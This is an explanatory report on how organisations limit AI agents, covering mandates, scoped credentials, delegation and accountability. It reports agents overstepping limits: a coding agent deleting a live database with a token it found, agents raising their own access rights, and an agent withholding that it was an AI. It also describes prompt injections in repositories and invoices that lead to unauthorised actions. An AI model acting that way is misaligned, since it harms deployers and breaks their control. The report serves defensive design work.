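# Enforcing limits on AI agents inside organisations, and who can compel accountability from outside

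## What AI agents are and what enforcing a limit on them means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can open an invoice, look up the supplier and send the money, whereas a chatbot might explain how to pay. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, similarly describes agents as systems that plan and take autonomous actions with effects in the real world.

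Organisations now let agents read records, spend money, change software and write to customers. They need ways to keep an agent within limits even when it makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it. Courts, customers and others outside the organisation also have an interest in those limits, and in holding someone accountable when they fail.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its actions run. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the cycle that turns text into action. The harness shows the model a list of available tools, and the model writes a structured request to use one. The harness then carries out the request and returns the result,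 which the model may use in choosing the next step.

Each of these is a tool call, an agent's request that makes an outside system read, write, send or change something. Looking up a customer's address and making a bank transfer are both tool calls, though their consequences differ. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools take actions.

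A harness can add its own restrictions, but it does not automatically isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, stresses that isolation depends on the environment the harness runs in. An agent on an employee's laptop may be able to access whatever the employee can.

A principal is a person, organisation or system whose authority others can represent, limit and audit. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use, is one principal, and the employee or customer who gives the agent a task is another. The developer that built the model is often a different company from the deployer. The authority of these parties can conflict. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the deployer's policy prohibits, and a deployer may connect a tool that a particular user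 has no right to use.

Agents also read material that no principal wrote. An agent that handles its user's email, for example, reads messages from strangers. Prompt injection is text in such material that steers the agent into acting against its principal's wishes. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes it as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent assigned to fix a small bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test, neither of which the developer who assigned the task asked for.

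### The same invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle the same invoices. The employee checks an invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to proceed or ask someone. The program quickly applies fixed matching and payment rules, and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

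Suppose invoice processing depends on a document-signing service, and the company's subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The program stops because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task, and try to pay.

That payment might pass every separate check, since the supplier may be on the approved list and the amount under the ceiling. But renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. In OpenAI's analysis, the deciding question is whether renewal is part of the assigned task, which neither the supplier list nor the payment ceiling can settle. Answering it requires a mandate, which is a written statement of what the agent may do and for whom, and an approval step that the agent cannot skip.

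In computer security, authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation decides whether that actor may take a particular action. A valid credential, such as a password or an access token, establishes the actor's identity but not whether the action is allowed.

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a block of storage, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The storage turned out to hold the company's live data.

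The storage belonged to Railway, a cloud provider, whose own account of the incident is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was genuine, so Railway's system ran the command as it would have run one from a routine script. The token also gave access to the customer's entire account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway had narrower tokens, including some that work only within one environment of one project, and the deletion should have failed with a token for the test environment alone. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

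### Instructions, advisory checks and enforced limits

Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that PocketOS had instructed its agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Such an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but it can't block the action if the model misreads the situation. OpenAI describes instructions alone as "a weak defense". Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, distinguishes written guidance, which shapes what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the harness enforces regardless of the model's judgment.

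An advisory check assesses a proposed action but does not stop it. It can be a second model that recommends escalation, or a rule that only writes to a log. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how customers of Amazon's cloud business can run a new rule this way on live requests. The system records every request the rule would have blocked, but lets them through. This is a sensible way to test a rule before relying on it, but it is easy to mistake for protection because AWS has one switch for each rule and another for the whole set. If an administrator leaves the set's switch on "log only", a rule marked "active" blocks nothing.

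An enforced limit holds whatever the agent decides. In an example from AWS, a rule permits a refund agent to issue refunds only below $500. With enforcement switched on, software outside the model checks each request and blocks anything that no rule permits, and a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. A customer may convince the agent to request a $5,000 refund, but the software will block it. Railway added a different kind of enforced limit after the PocketOS deletion. Its system now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those requested by other software, so an agent can still order a deletion, but a person has two days to undo it.

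Enforced limits have gaps too, because each one checks only something specific. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends restrictions on files and network access that do not depend on how a command is worded. The $500 rule checks each refund separately, so it would allow a hundred refunds of $499. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in the field.

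An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do with all its limits in place. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad one on its own, but it has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route.

### How often agents exceed their permissions

The available figures come from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, collected 445 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 for *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). When asked whether agents in their organisations go beyond their intended permissions, 8 percent said never and 53 percent said occasionally or sometimes. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire,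 according to the Alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

Zenity's chief executive described violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which counts everyone outside the 8 percent. This overstates the result, because occasional violations are not routine, and it assumes that none of the remaining 39 percent did not know. The violations also vary widely in gravity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the examples of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one of them for a quote, and an agent that raises its own access rights while resolving a support ticket. The survey counts organisations, so it gives no rate per task. A firm with one stray email in a year could give the same answer as a firm with one a month.

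The survey could overstate or understate how common violations are. Zenity gains from alarming results, but only 16 percent of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some violations may have gone unnoticed and unreported.

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports similar results from a later poll of 202 IT and security leaders, which the research firm EMA ran for Cequence, another security vendor. Sixty-five percent had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, made up of 29 percent who reported measurable harm, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36 percent who caught the problem in time. Agents probably overstep at least occasionally in most organisations that use them, but nobody has shown how often they do so per thousand actions.

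The surveys also suggest that few organisations enforce limits at the moment an agent acts. In the EMA poll, 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33 percent gave agents access fitted to the task, and 34 percent checked authorisation when the agent tried to act. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey with 418 responses, financed by the vendor Token Security. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11 percent of those respondents block the action automatically, 38 percent require human approval, and 24 percent require a log entry, which is useful afterwards but does not prevent the action.

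### Two senses of "accountable participant"

When limits fail, someone has to be accountable for the failure. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, looked for a workable definition of accountability across law, politics, management and computer science, and found little agreement. One review they cite counted 113 different conceptions in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. The common core is that one party must explain its conduct and another may demand the explanation and act on it.

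The process has three phases. The first party gives an account of what it did. The two parties then debate it, with further questions and justifications. Finally, the second party reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction or another remedy, such as compensating those affected, correcting the error or making a change to prevent a repeat. Cranefield and Oren use the political scientist Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft and hard accountability. Soft accountability only requires a party to answer questions, while hard accountability also requires a power to sanction or compensate.

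By that standard, the PocketOS agent was barely accountable. When the company's founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent also faced no consequences. Railway restored the data and changed its system, and the founder contacted lawyers.

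Calls to treat agents as accountable participants can therefore mean two things. The first is that an agent should be a traceable actor, so that each act can be linked to an identified agent and to a person or organisation that answers for it. Surapani and colleagues write that every consequential action should be traceable to a human principal, within the bounds of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. OpenAI likewise holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. Many organisations cannot yet meet this standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), a survey commissioned by the vendor Aembit, found that 68 percent cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

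In the second sense, the agent itself bears duties and faces sanctions. Cranefield and Oren partly move towards this. They argue that most research treats AI systems as objects of accountability, which humans track and constrain, and they ask what an agent would need to take part by giving accounts, demanding them from others and improving as a result. They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake response in which a supply robot arrives hours late. A human operator questions the robot, learns that it followed a rule about when to request fresh maps, and changes the rule for all the robots. Later, a supervisor finds that the same operator had postponed drone maintenance without consulting a technician, and changes the procedure for postponing maintenance.

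The remedies in this story are new rules and new orders, and nobody punishes a robot. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That argument assumes the agent has something to lose, and it is unclear what a language model would lose when a deployer can copy, restart or replace it. *The Participant Abstraction*, an essay on AI "digital workers", also gives the agent its own role and responsibilities, but leaves enforcement to the organisation, which checks each action against the mandate and can override it.

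Most outside pressure is for traceability. Courts, regulators, auditors, insurers and business customers need an organisation behind the agent that can explain itself and pay for losses. Website operators want to know which agent is visiting and for whom it acts. None of them would gain much from a duty that rested on the agent alone, since an agent has no assets for a claimant to collect. The second sense is chiefly a matter for legislatures, which could impose duties on agents by law and even make them legal persons, or could rule this out.

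## Deciding what an agent may do

Someone has to decide on a limit before software can enforce it. That decision starts from a business purpose, such as paying suppliers on time, and should end in a mandate precise enough to check an agent's actions against.

### From a purpose to limits

The first step is an inventory, since an organisation can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. OpenAI advises security teams to list every agent in trial or full use, with its business purpose, its owner, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The consultancy Bain would also include agents still in development, and record each agent's autonomy and the models it may use. Many companies would struggle to complete such a list. The Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey found unknown agents in 82 percent of enterprises.

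Each agent needs a named owner. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says the owner should be one specific executive who answers for the agent's results, and that people rather than AI should write its statement of purpose.

The owner then works out everything the agent could reach, which is often more than the task needs. An agent that collects invoices from an employee's mailbox, for example, can usually read the rest of the mailbox too. Where the agent can send things matters as much as what it can read.

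The owner can use this to estimate the agent's blast radius. OpenAI pairs it with a narrower measure, the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to release can, at worst, produce a bad draft on its own, while one that can release payments itself can lose money. Asking the same agent to double-check its work does not count as an independent decision, because whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again.

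The owner can now sort actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval, and those it may never take. Sorting actions rather than applications is important because one connection may allow several actions that differ in risk. OpenAI says the risks are very different for searching a company's support tickets, changing them, sending messages outside the company and administering the ticket system. Bain recommends that a person confirm any high-stakes or irreversible action after the agent has stated its plan, and that companies start with work whose actions they can reverse.

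### Why tools need review in combination

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent can leak little if it can read confidential records but not send them anywhere, or if it can email outsiders but has no access to confidential information. As OpenAI notes, an agent that can both read the records and email outsiders can disclose them, and a prompt injection in one incoming email could be enough to make it do so. OpenAI also gives the example of a shell, which runs commands on a computer, paired with unrestricted internet access. An agent with both can get around limits on its other tools, for instance by contacting a service directly.

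Accountants deal with the same problem by separating duties. If an agent can add suppliers to the approved list and also pay approved suppliers, it can pay anyone, even if the payment software enforces the list perfectly. The company has to take away one of the tools or require a person to approve new suppliers before the agent can pay them.

Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so reviewers need a way to find the risky ones. OpenAI recommends recording the expected effect of each tool, which lets a reviewer look for pairings such as "reads customer data" and "sends messages outside". The record needs to be kept up to date, because an update may let a connection that only reads data today change it as well. OpenAI also recommends keeping any such new action switched off until the responsible person has reviewed it.

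### The mandate of an invoice agent

Suppose a food wholesaler receives about 30 supplier invoices a day, most of them for a few hundred dollars, and wants an agent to pay the routine ones. Its finance director might sign this mandate:

| Clause | Terms | What software can enforce | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and delivery notes, and pay those that match. Do nothing else, even if it would help. | The agent has only the tools for this task. | Whether an unusual step belongs to the task |
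| Owner | Ana Ruiz, head of accounts payable. If she leaves, the agent stops until the finance director names a successor. | Access ends when the owner's staff account closes. | Whether the owner supervises the agent properly |
| Data | Read invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes and the supplier list. Change none of them. | Read-only access to those records and no others | Whether the records are right |
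| Payment ceiling | Pay up to $2,000 per invoice alone, and up to $10,000 with a clerk's approval. Leave larger invoices to staff. | The amounts and the approval step | Whether the clerk should approve |
| Daily total | Pay at most $15,000 a day without approval. | A running total | Whether a busy day justifies an exception |
| Permitted vendors | Pay only suppliers on the approved list, at the bank account recorded there. | The name and account number | Whether a supplier belongs on the list |
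| Forbidden commitments | Do not sign, renew, extend or cancel a contract, accept new terms or make promises. | No signing tool, and no payment without an open purchase order | Whether a message amounts to a promise |
| Disclosure | Tell suppliers that they are dealing with an AI agent. | A fixed notice on every message | Whether the rest of the message misleads |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Access ends on that date. | Whether to renew |

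Software handles the numbers, lists and dates well because it can check each payment against them before the money leaves. The daily total limits the sum of payments that each fall just under the ceiling. If a fraudster or a fault led this agent to pay bad invoices, it could lose $15,000 in a day, or $75,000 if nobody reviewed the payments for five working days. The vendor clause makes such losses easier to recover because the money would go to known suppliers.

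A supplier could still get around the payment limit by splitting an $8,000 invoice into four of $2,000, each of which the agent could pay without a clerk. Software can catch this by adding up payments against each purchase order, but only if someone thinks to write that rule.

The ban on commitments is the hardest clause to enforce. The supplier list and the payment ceiling would let through the document-signing renewal in OpenAI's example, but the purchase-order rule would stop it because nobody has raised an order for another year. Software can look up a purchase order more easily than it can work out what a payment means.

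That rule can't catch a promise in an email. Thoughtworks proposes software that scans contract drafts for forbidden terms, such as unlimited liability or arbitration abroad, and halts the negotiation when it finds one. But a scanner has to interpret language, so it can miss a term in unfamiliar wording, and a supplier may be able to hold the wholesaler to a promise that the mandate forbade. The wholesaler would be safer if the agent chose from fixed message templates and a clerk approved any other message.

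### The Andon Labs shop

In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent a very broad mandate. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop and left the rest to the agent, Luna, which was built on Anthropic's Claude models and had $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to the company's account, quoted by blooloop. The local news site SFist (2026) reports that the only conditions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff, and the shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April.

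The founders gave Luna this freedom deliberately. In a post quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they wrote that they expect AI-run businesses to come whether or not they build one, and want to run one first while measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. The shop is therefore a good test of what a thin mandate leaves out, but a poor guide to how often an agent with a careful mandate would go wrong.

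Thoughtworks criticises the experiment for having no governance document, no designated principal and no clear chain of liability. It cites Luna's attempt to hire a painter in Afghanistan, after a mistake with a vendor form, and its failure to schedule staff for opening day. This criticism is only partly fair, because Andon Labs kept important controls outside the agent. The company itself signed the lease, which costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, far more than Luna's whole budget. It also formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that a monitoring system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who can intervene. However, such a system can only detect breaches of written rules, so it also depends on the mandate.

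Several incidents suggest that a mandate needs more than a budget and a profit target. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna did not tell job candidates or suppliers that it was an AI unless they pressed it, which is why the wholesaler's mandate has a disclosure clause. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, many suppliers asked for a Swedish digital identity, which an AI cannot hold. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that the café's agent, Mona, signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. A cap on single payments would not prevent that, because each monthly bill may be small, so the mandate has to limit both the length and the cost of a commitment.

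Other mistakes would pass almost any rule. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account of the café, quoted by Willison (2026). These purchases were cheap, lawful and made for the right business. A company could require approval whenever an agent orders a new kind of product, but someone who knows the kitchen still has to look at the order.

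Luna wrote an attendance policy at the shop and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. In its post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs acknowledged that it had to remind the agent to act. An agent may lose a rule that exists only in its memory, so a mandate should be stored where software can consult it.

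Luna also had wide discretion over when to ask for help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and appealing to "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. But an agent won't ask for help with a problem it doesn't notice. In an earlier experiment with a shop in its own offices, Anthropic found that customers could talk the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. Fixed approval thresholds are safer because they don't depend on the agent noticing a problem.

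etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained and revenue was about $20,000, roughly what the AI model itself had cost. Luna had stayed within its budget but had not made a profit. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since begun offering the underlying platform, Pion, to outside users through a waiting list. Those users can give their agents as little as a general direction, so many will face the same choice about how much to write down.

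### Whether the rules of human organisations carry over

Job descriptions, spending authority and separate duties all come from managing people. Bain recommends treating each agent like an employee, and Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) suggests that some management techniques may work for both people and AI, because developers use human feedback to train AI. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea furthest.

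They propose that an organisational principle H is worth adopting if a system S performs better with it than with a baseline principle H₀, on average over a set of tasks T. In symbols, E_T[R(S; H)] > E_T[R(S; H₀)], where R measures performance. They do not run this test on the principles they recommend, but argue from parallels with human organisations and from other researchers' experiments, so their principles are best read as hypotheses.

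Xian and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent costs more to monitor than a specialised one, because it can do many more things, though the specialised agent costs more to adapt to new work. This favours giving invoice payment and supplier negotiation to separate agents with separate mandates. They also compare two ways of dividing medical work among agents, by field of expertise or by step in a standard procedure. Dividing it by step makes compliance easier to enforce, because decisions follow a predictable path.

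Xian and colleagues' proposal to appoint some agents as compliance officers over others is less secure. They acknowledge that systems of agents are easier to manipulate than a model on its own, and that language models do not consistently keep to assigned roles over long exchanges. They also concede that an agent system cannot simply copy the structure of a human organisation.

Of the methods companies use to manage employees, incentives transfer worst to AI agents. A company can motivate employees with pay and the prospect of promotion. The closest equivalent Xian and colleagues identify for agents is the reward signal that shapes a model's behaviour, which most deployers do not control. The organisational rules most likely to work for agents would also restrain a careless or dishonest employee, such as a spending ceiling or a second signature. Rules that rely on the worker's memory or willingness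 to ask for help are much weaker, as Andon Labs found.

### Expanding the mandate, and the cost of keeping it narrow

When an agent works well, people soon ask to give it more to do. OpenAI recommends that before any expansion, the company write down how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. The company should repeat this review when the agent gets a new tool, data source or operating environment, even if nobody thinks of the change as an expansion. Bain holds that companies should give an agent more autonomy only on the basis of demonstrated performance, and should check results in the systems the agent touched instead of trusting its own report.

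Suppose the wholesaler wants to raise the agent's payment ceiling from $2,000 to $5,000. Clerks have been approving payments in that range, so the owner can count how many they rejected or corrected. But a good record on genuine invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle forged ones, so the owner should also test it with invoices that contain hidden instructions. The owner should review the daily total too, since three payments of $5,000 would use it up.

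Refusing to expand the agent's mandate also has drawbacks. On a busy day the agent may reach its $15,000 limit by noon, leaving suppliers unpaid until a clerk steps in. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards less governed alternatives. If an employee gives the invoices to a personal agent, the inventory and the mandate's limits no longer cover that work, so a very strict rule could increase the company's total risk.

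OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens. The Cloud Security Alliance's finding about unknown agents doesn't show how often it happens either, because staff may adopt an unapproved agent when the company offers none. Making exceptions easy to request is still sensible. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. At the wholesaler, a clerk could see that the daily total had run out and ask the owner for another $5,000 until midnight.

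## Giving an agent its own identity and a limited share of authority

The food wholesaler's mandate lets its invoice agent make payments of up to $2,000 on its own and reserves larger ones for staff. The payment software can apply that rule only if it can tell the agent from the staff, so the agent needs its own identity. It also needs credentials that give it no more authority than its current task requires.

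### Why an agent shouldn't borrow a login

The quickest way to set up an agent is often to let it use an employee's account. Suppose Ben, a clerk at the wholesaler, gives the invoice agent his password. The agent can now do anything Ben's account allows, including approving payments of up to $10,000. It could request an $8,000 payment and then approve it, and the payment software would record the approval as Ben's.

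If that payment were a mistake, the log would show that Ben had made it. Ben would deny it, and the company would have no good way to check. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction even if they deny it. The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under that person's account, which is the setup many developers prefer.

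A shared API key is no better. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, gives broad access, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may find it, as the PocketOS agent found its token. If three agents share a key, the service's log doesn't show which one acted, and cancelling the key to stop one agent stops all three.

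Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) reject static keys for agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. They want each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists, and a credential cryptographically tied to that identifier. OpenAI treats identity as a combination of the agent's software components, the running copy of the program, the current task and the session.

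The two approaches are compatible if the agent's name stays fixed while its authority changes with each task. Surapani and colleagues favour this arrangement. The permanent record would list the agent's owner, permitted tools and whether it may create other agents. The company would keep the record after retiring the agent, so that it could still trace old log entries to an owner.

However, the invoice agent may behave quite differently under the same name if the wholesaler switches to another model or rewrites the instructions. Surapani and colleagues therefore count either change as a reason to withdraw existing credentials.

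### From a request to a short-lived credential

Ben should be able to give the agent work without giving it his password. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, already lets a program act for a person in this way, for example when someone allows an app to read their calendar. OpenAI describes a version for agents built around a task token, a digital record of who asked for the work and what it covers. At the wholesaler, it might work like this:

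1. Ben signs in to the company's login system and asks the agent to find this week's invoices that don't match their purchase orders.
2. The agent's runtime, meaning the running copy of its software, proves its own identity with a credential it received when it started.
3. The company's authorisation server issues a task token that links Ben, the runtime and the permitted scope of the job.
4. When the agent needs the purchase orders, its harness exchanges the task token for a credential that allows it only to read that database, and only for ten minutes.
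5. The database checks the credential and returns the orders. To read the delivery notes, the harness has to obtain a different credential.
6. When the job ends, the company cancels any remaining authority. If it misses a credential, that credential still stops working after ten minutes.

According to Kasselman and colleagues, the credential in step 4 should identify both the agent and the person it acts for, and the database must take both into account. Other fields specify the service where the credential is valid, the permitted actions and the expiry time. The log can then record that the invoice agent read the orders on Ben's behalf.

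Step 2 raises the question of how an agent gets its first credential when it has none to show. The platform that starts the agent can vouch for it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the platform first check, for example, where the software is running and whether anyone has altered it. Surapani and colleagues add that this first credential should prove only which program is running. It shouldn't let the agent read even one invoice, or it would become another credential that gives access to everything.

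The language model doesn't need access to these credentials. It writes a request for the purchase orders, and the harness attaches the credential when carrying out the request. Kasselman and colleagues require this separation because a prompt injection can't make a model reveal a credential it never received.

A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but software can do a lot in ten minutes. Some credentials therefore work only if whoever presents them also proves possession of a secret cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that services use transaction tokens among themselves, each valid for only one specific transaction. For example, someone who found the token for a $300 payment in a log could not use it to pay $3,000.

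Expiry times are also a poor match for the length of a task. A ten-minute credential may outlast a two-minute task or run out in the middle of an hour-long one. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorisation decay" for the broader problem of permission becoming stale as work goes on, so that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Limits on the number of uses help, as do fresh checks at set points, but too many checks tire people into granting broad permission to stop the requests.

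The hardest part is translating Ben's sentence, "find the invoices that don't match", into permissions. Ordinary OAuth permissions are labels such as "files.read", which don't specify which files the agent may read or why. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include details of a specific transaction, but someone or something still has to work out what the request requires. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover the method.

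### How authority shrinks as it passes down a chain

Larger jobs often involve several agents. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of principals:

- The user is the person whose request starts the work and whose authority everything else depends on.
- The deployer configures the agent, sets its policies and issues its credentials.
- The main agent interprets the request, divides up the work and chooses tools.
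- Sub-agents do parts of the work, sometimes with their own instructions, memories and credentials.
- Tools, such as databases and email services, carry out the final action.

At the wholesaler, these could be Ben, the company, the invoice agent, a helper agent that reads scanned invoices, and the invoice archive. Authority passes down this delegation chain, and each handover may only preserve or narrow it. The security term for this narrowing is attenuation.

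The rule is easy to express with sets. Treat each permission as an action on an object, such as reading a particular invoice. Let U be everything Ben may do, and M everything the company's mandate allows the agent to do. The chain starts with their intersection, the permissions that appear in both sets:

P₀ = U ∩ M

At each later step k, the recipient gets only those permissions that the previous holder had and that its own part of the job needs, written Nₖ:

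Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ ∩ Nₖ

An intersection contains only what is in both sets, so P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, and no recipient can have more authority than the one before it.

The wholesaler receives about 150 invoices in a working week. For Ben's request, a three-step chain could look like this:

| Step | Recipient | What its part of the job needs | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ben, acting through the agent | Not yet decided | Read invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes and the supplier list; pay up to $2,000; message suppliers |
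| 1 | Main agent | Read this week's 150 invoices and the matching orders and delivery notes | Everything it needs |
| 2 | Sub-agent that reads scans | Read the 150 invoices; message suppliers about illegible ones | Read the 150 invoices |
| 3 | Invoice archive, for one tool call | Read invoice 4471 | Read invoice 4471 |

Ben may correct a delivery note, but the mandate doesn't let the agent change any records, so that permission is excluded from the start. The power to pay is removed at step 1, because finding mismatches doesn't involve paying anyone.

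At step 2, the sub-agent needs to message suppliers but can't, because the main agent has no such permission to pass on. If the messages are necessary, the agent has to request more authority. OpenAI recommends issuing a new grant in such cases rather than silently expanding access. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "allow" in the agent's own window is not enough until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant.

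Even under this rule, a manipulated sub-agent could read all 150 invoices when it needed only one. A manipulated main agent could also exaggerate what the job needs and receive more than it should, though never more than P₀. It is therefore safer to decide what the job needs before any agent reads material from outsiders. The authorisation server should also calculate the intersection itself, because a manipulated agent might get it wrong.

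One alternative is a macaroon, a credential whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. The main agent could add "only invoice 4471" and "expires at noon" to its own macaroon and pass the result to the sub-agent without contacting a server. Surapani and colleagues caution that this works only if the tool that finally receives the macaroon can interpret the added restrictions.

Narrowing each permission also doesn't control what an agent can infer by combining the data it reads. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts. Together, these may reveal a relationship that no single source shows.

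### The confused deputy

A handover that fails to narrow authority can create a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do something that person has no right to do. An example adapted from Surapani and colleagues shows how this could happen at the wholesaler.

Ben again asks the agent to find invoices that don't match. One supplier has billed $1,900 for goods that arrived incomplete, and has hidden an instruction in the invoice to pay immediately. The main agent treats the instruction as part of the job and passes it to a second sub-agent, which handles payments. That sub-agent pays the invoice using its own permanent credential, which allows payments of up to $2,000.

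The payment software lets the payment through because the credential is genuine, the supplier is on the approved list, the amount is under the ceiling and there is an open purchase order. But Ben asked only for a list of problem invoices, and the supplier has obtained a payment that nobody at the company authorised.

Under the shrinking rule, the payment would have failed, because the main agent had only read permissions and so had no power to pay that it could pass on. The payment went through because the sub-agent used its own credential instead of one derived from Ben's request.

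Confused deputies are much older than AI agents, but Surapani and colleagues identify several ways agents make them harder to prevent. The attacker's request can be an ordinary sentence in a document, whereas older attacks typically needed a specially constructed command. No fixed rule determines whether a language model will follow that sentence. Authority is also spread across people, companies and programs, so the service that receives the final request may be able to identify only the last holder of a credential.

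The wholesaler could fix the problem by taking away the sub-agent's permanent credential. The payment software would then accept only credentials derived from a task token, and would check each one before paying. This requires more exchanges with the authorisation server, and every tool has to support the new credentials.

Object-capability design goes further by letting a component use only the authority it receives with a specific job, so it has no unrelated authority for an attacker to exploit. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that enforces this all the way from user to tool.

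### Whose orders the agents obeyed in *Agents of Chaos*

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what agents do when several people give them orders. For *Agents of Chaos*, they invited twenty AI researchers to interact with a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the systems.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and the agents managed their own email accounts and used the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The other participants were non-owners, who could talk to the agent but had no authority over it.

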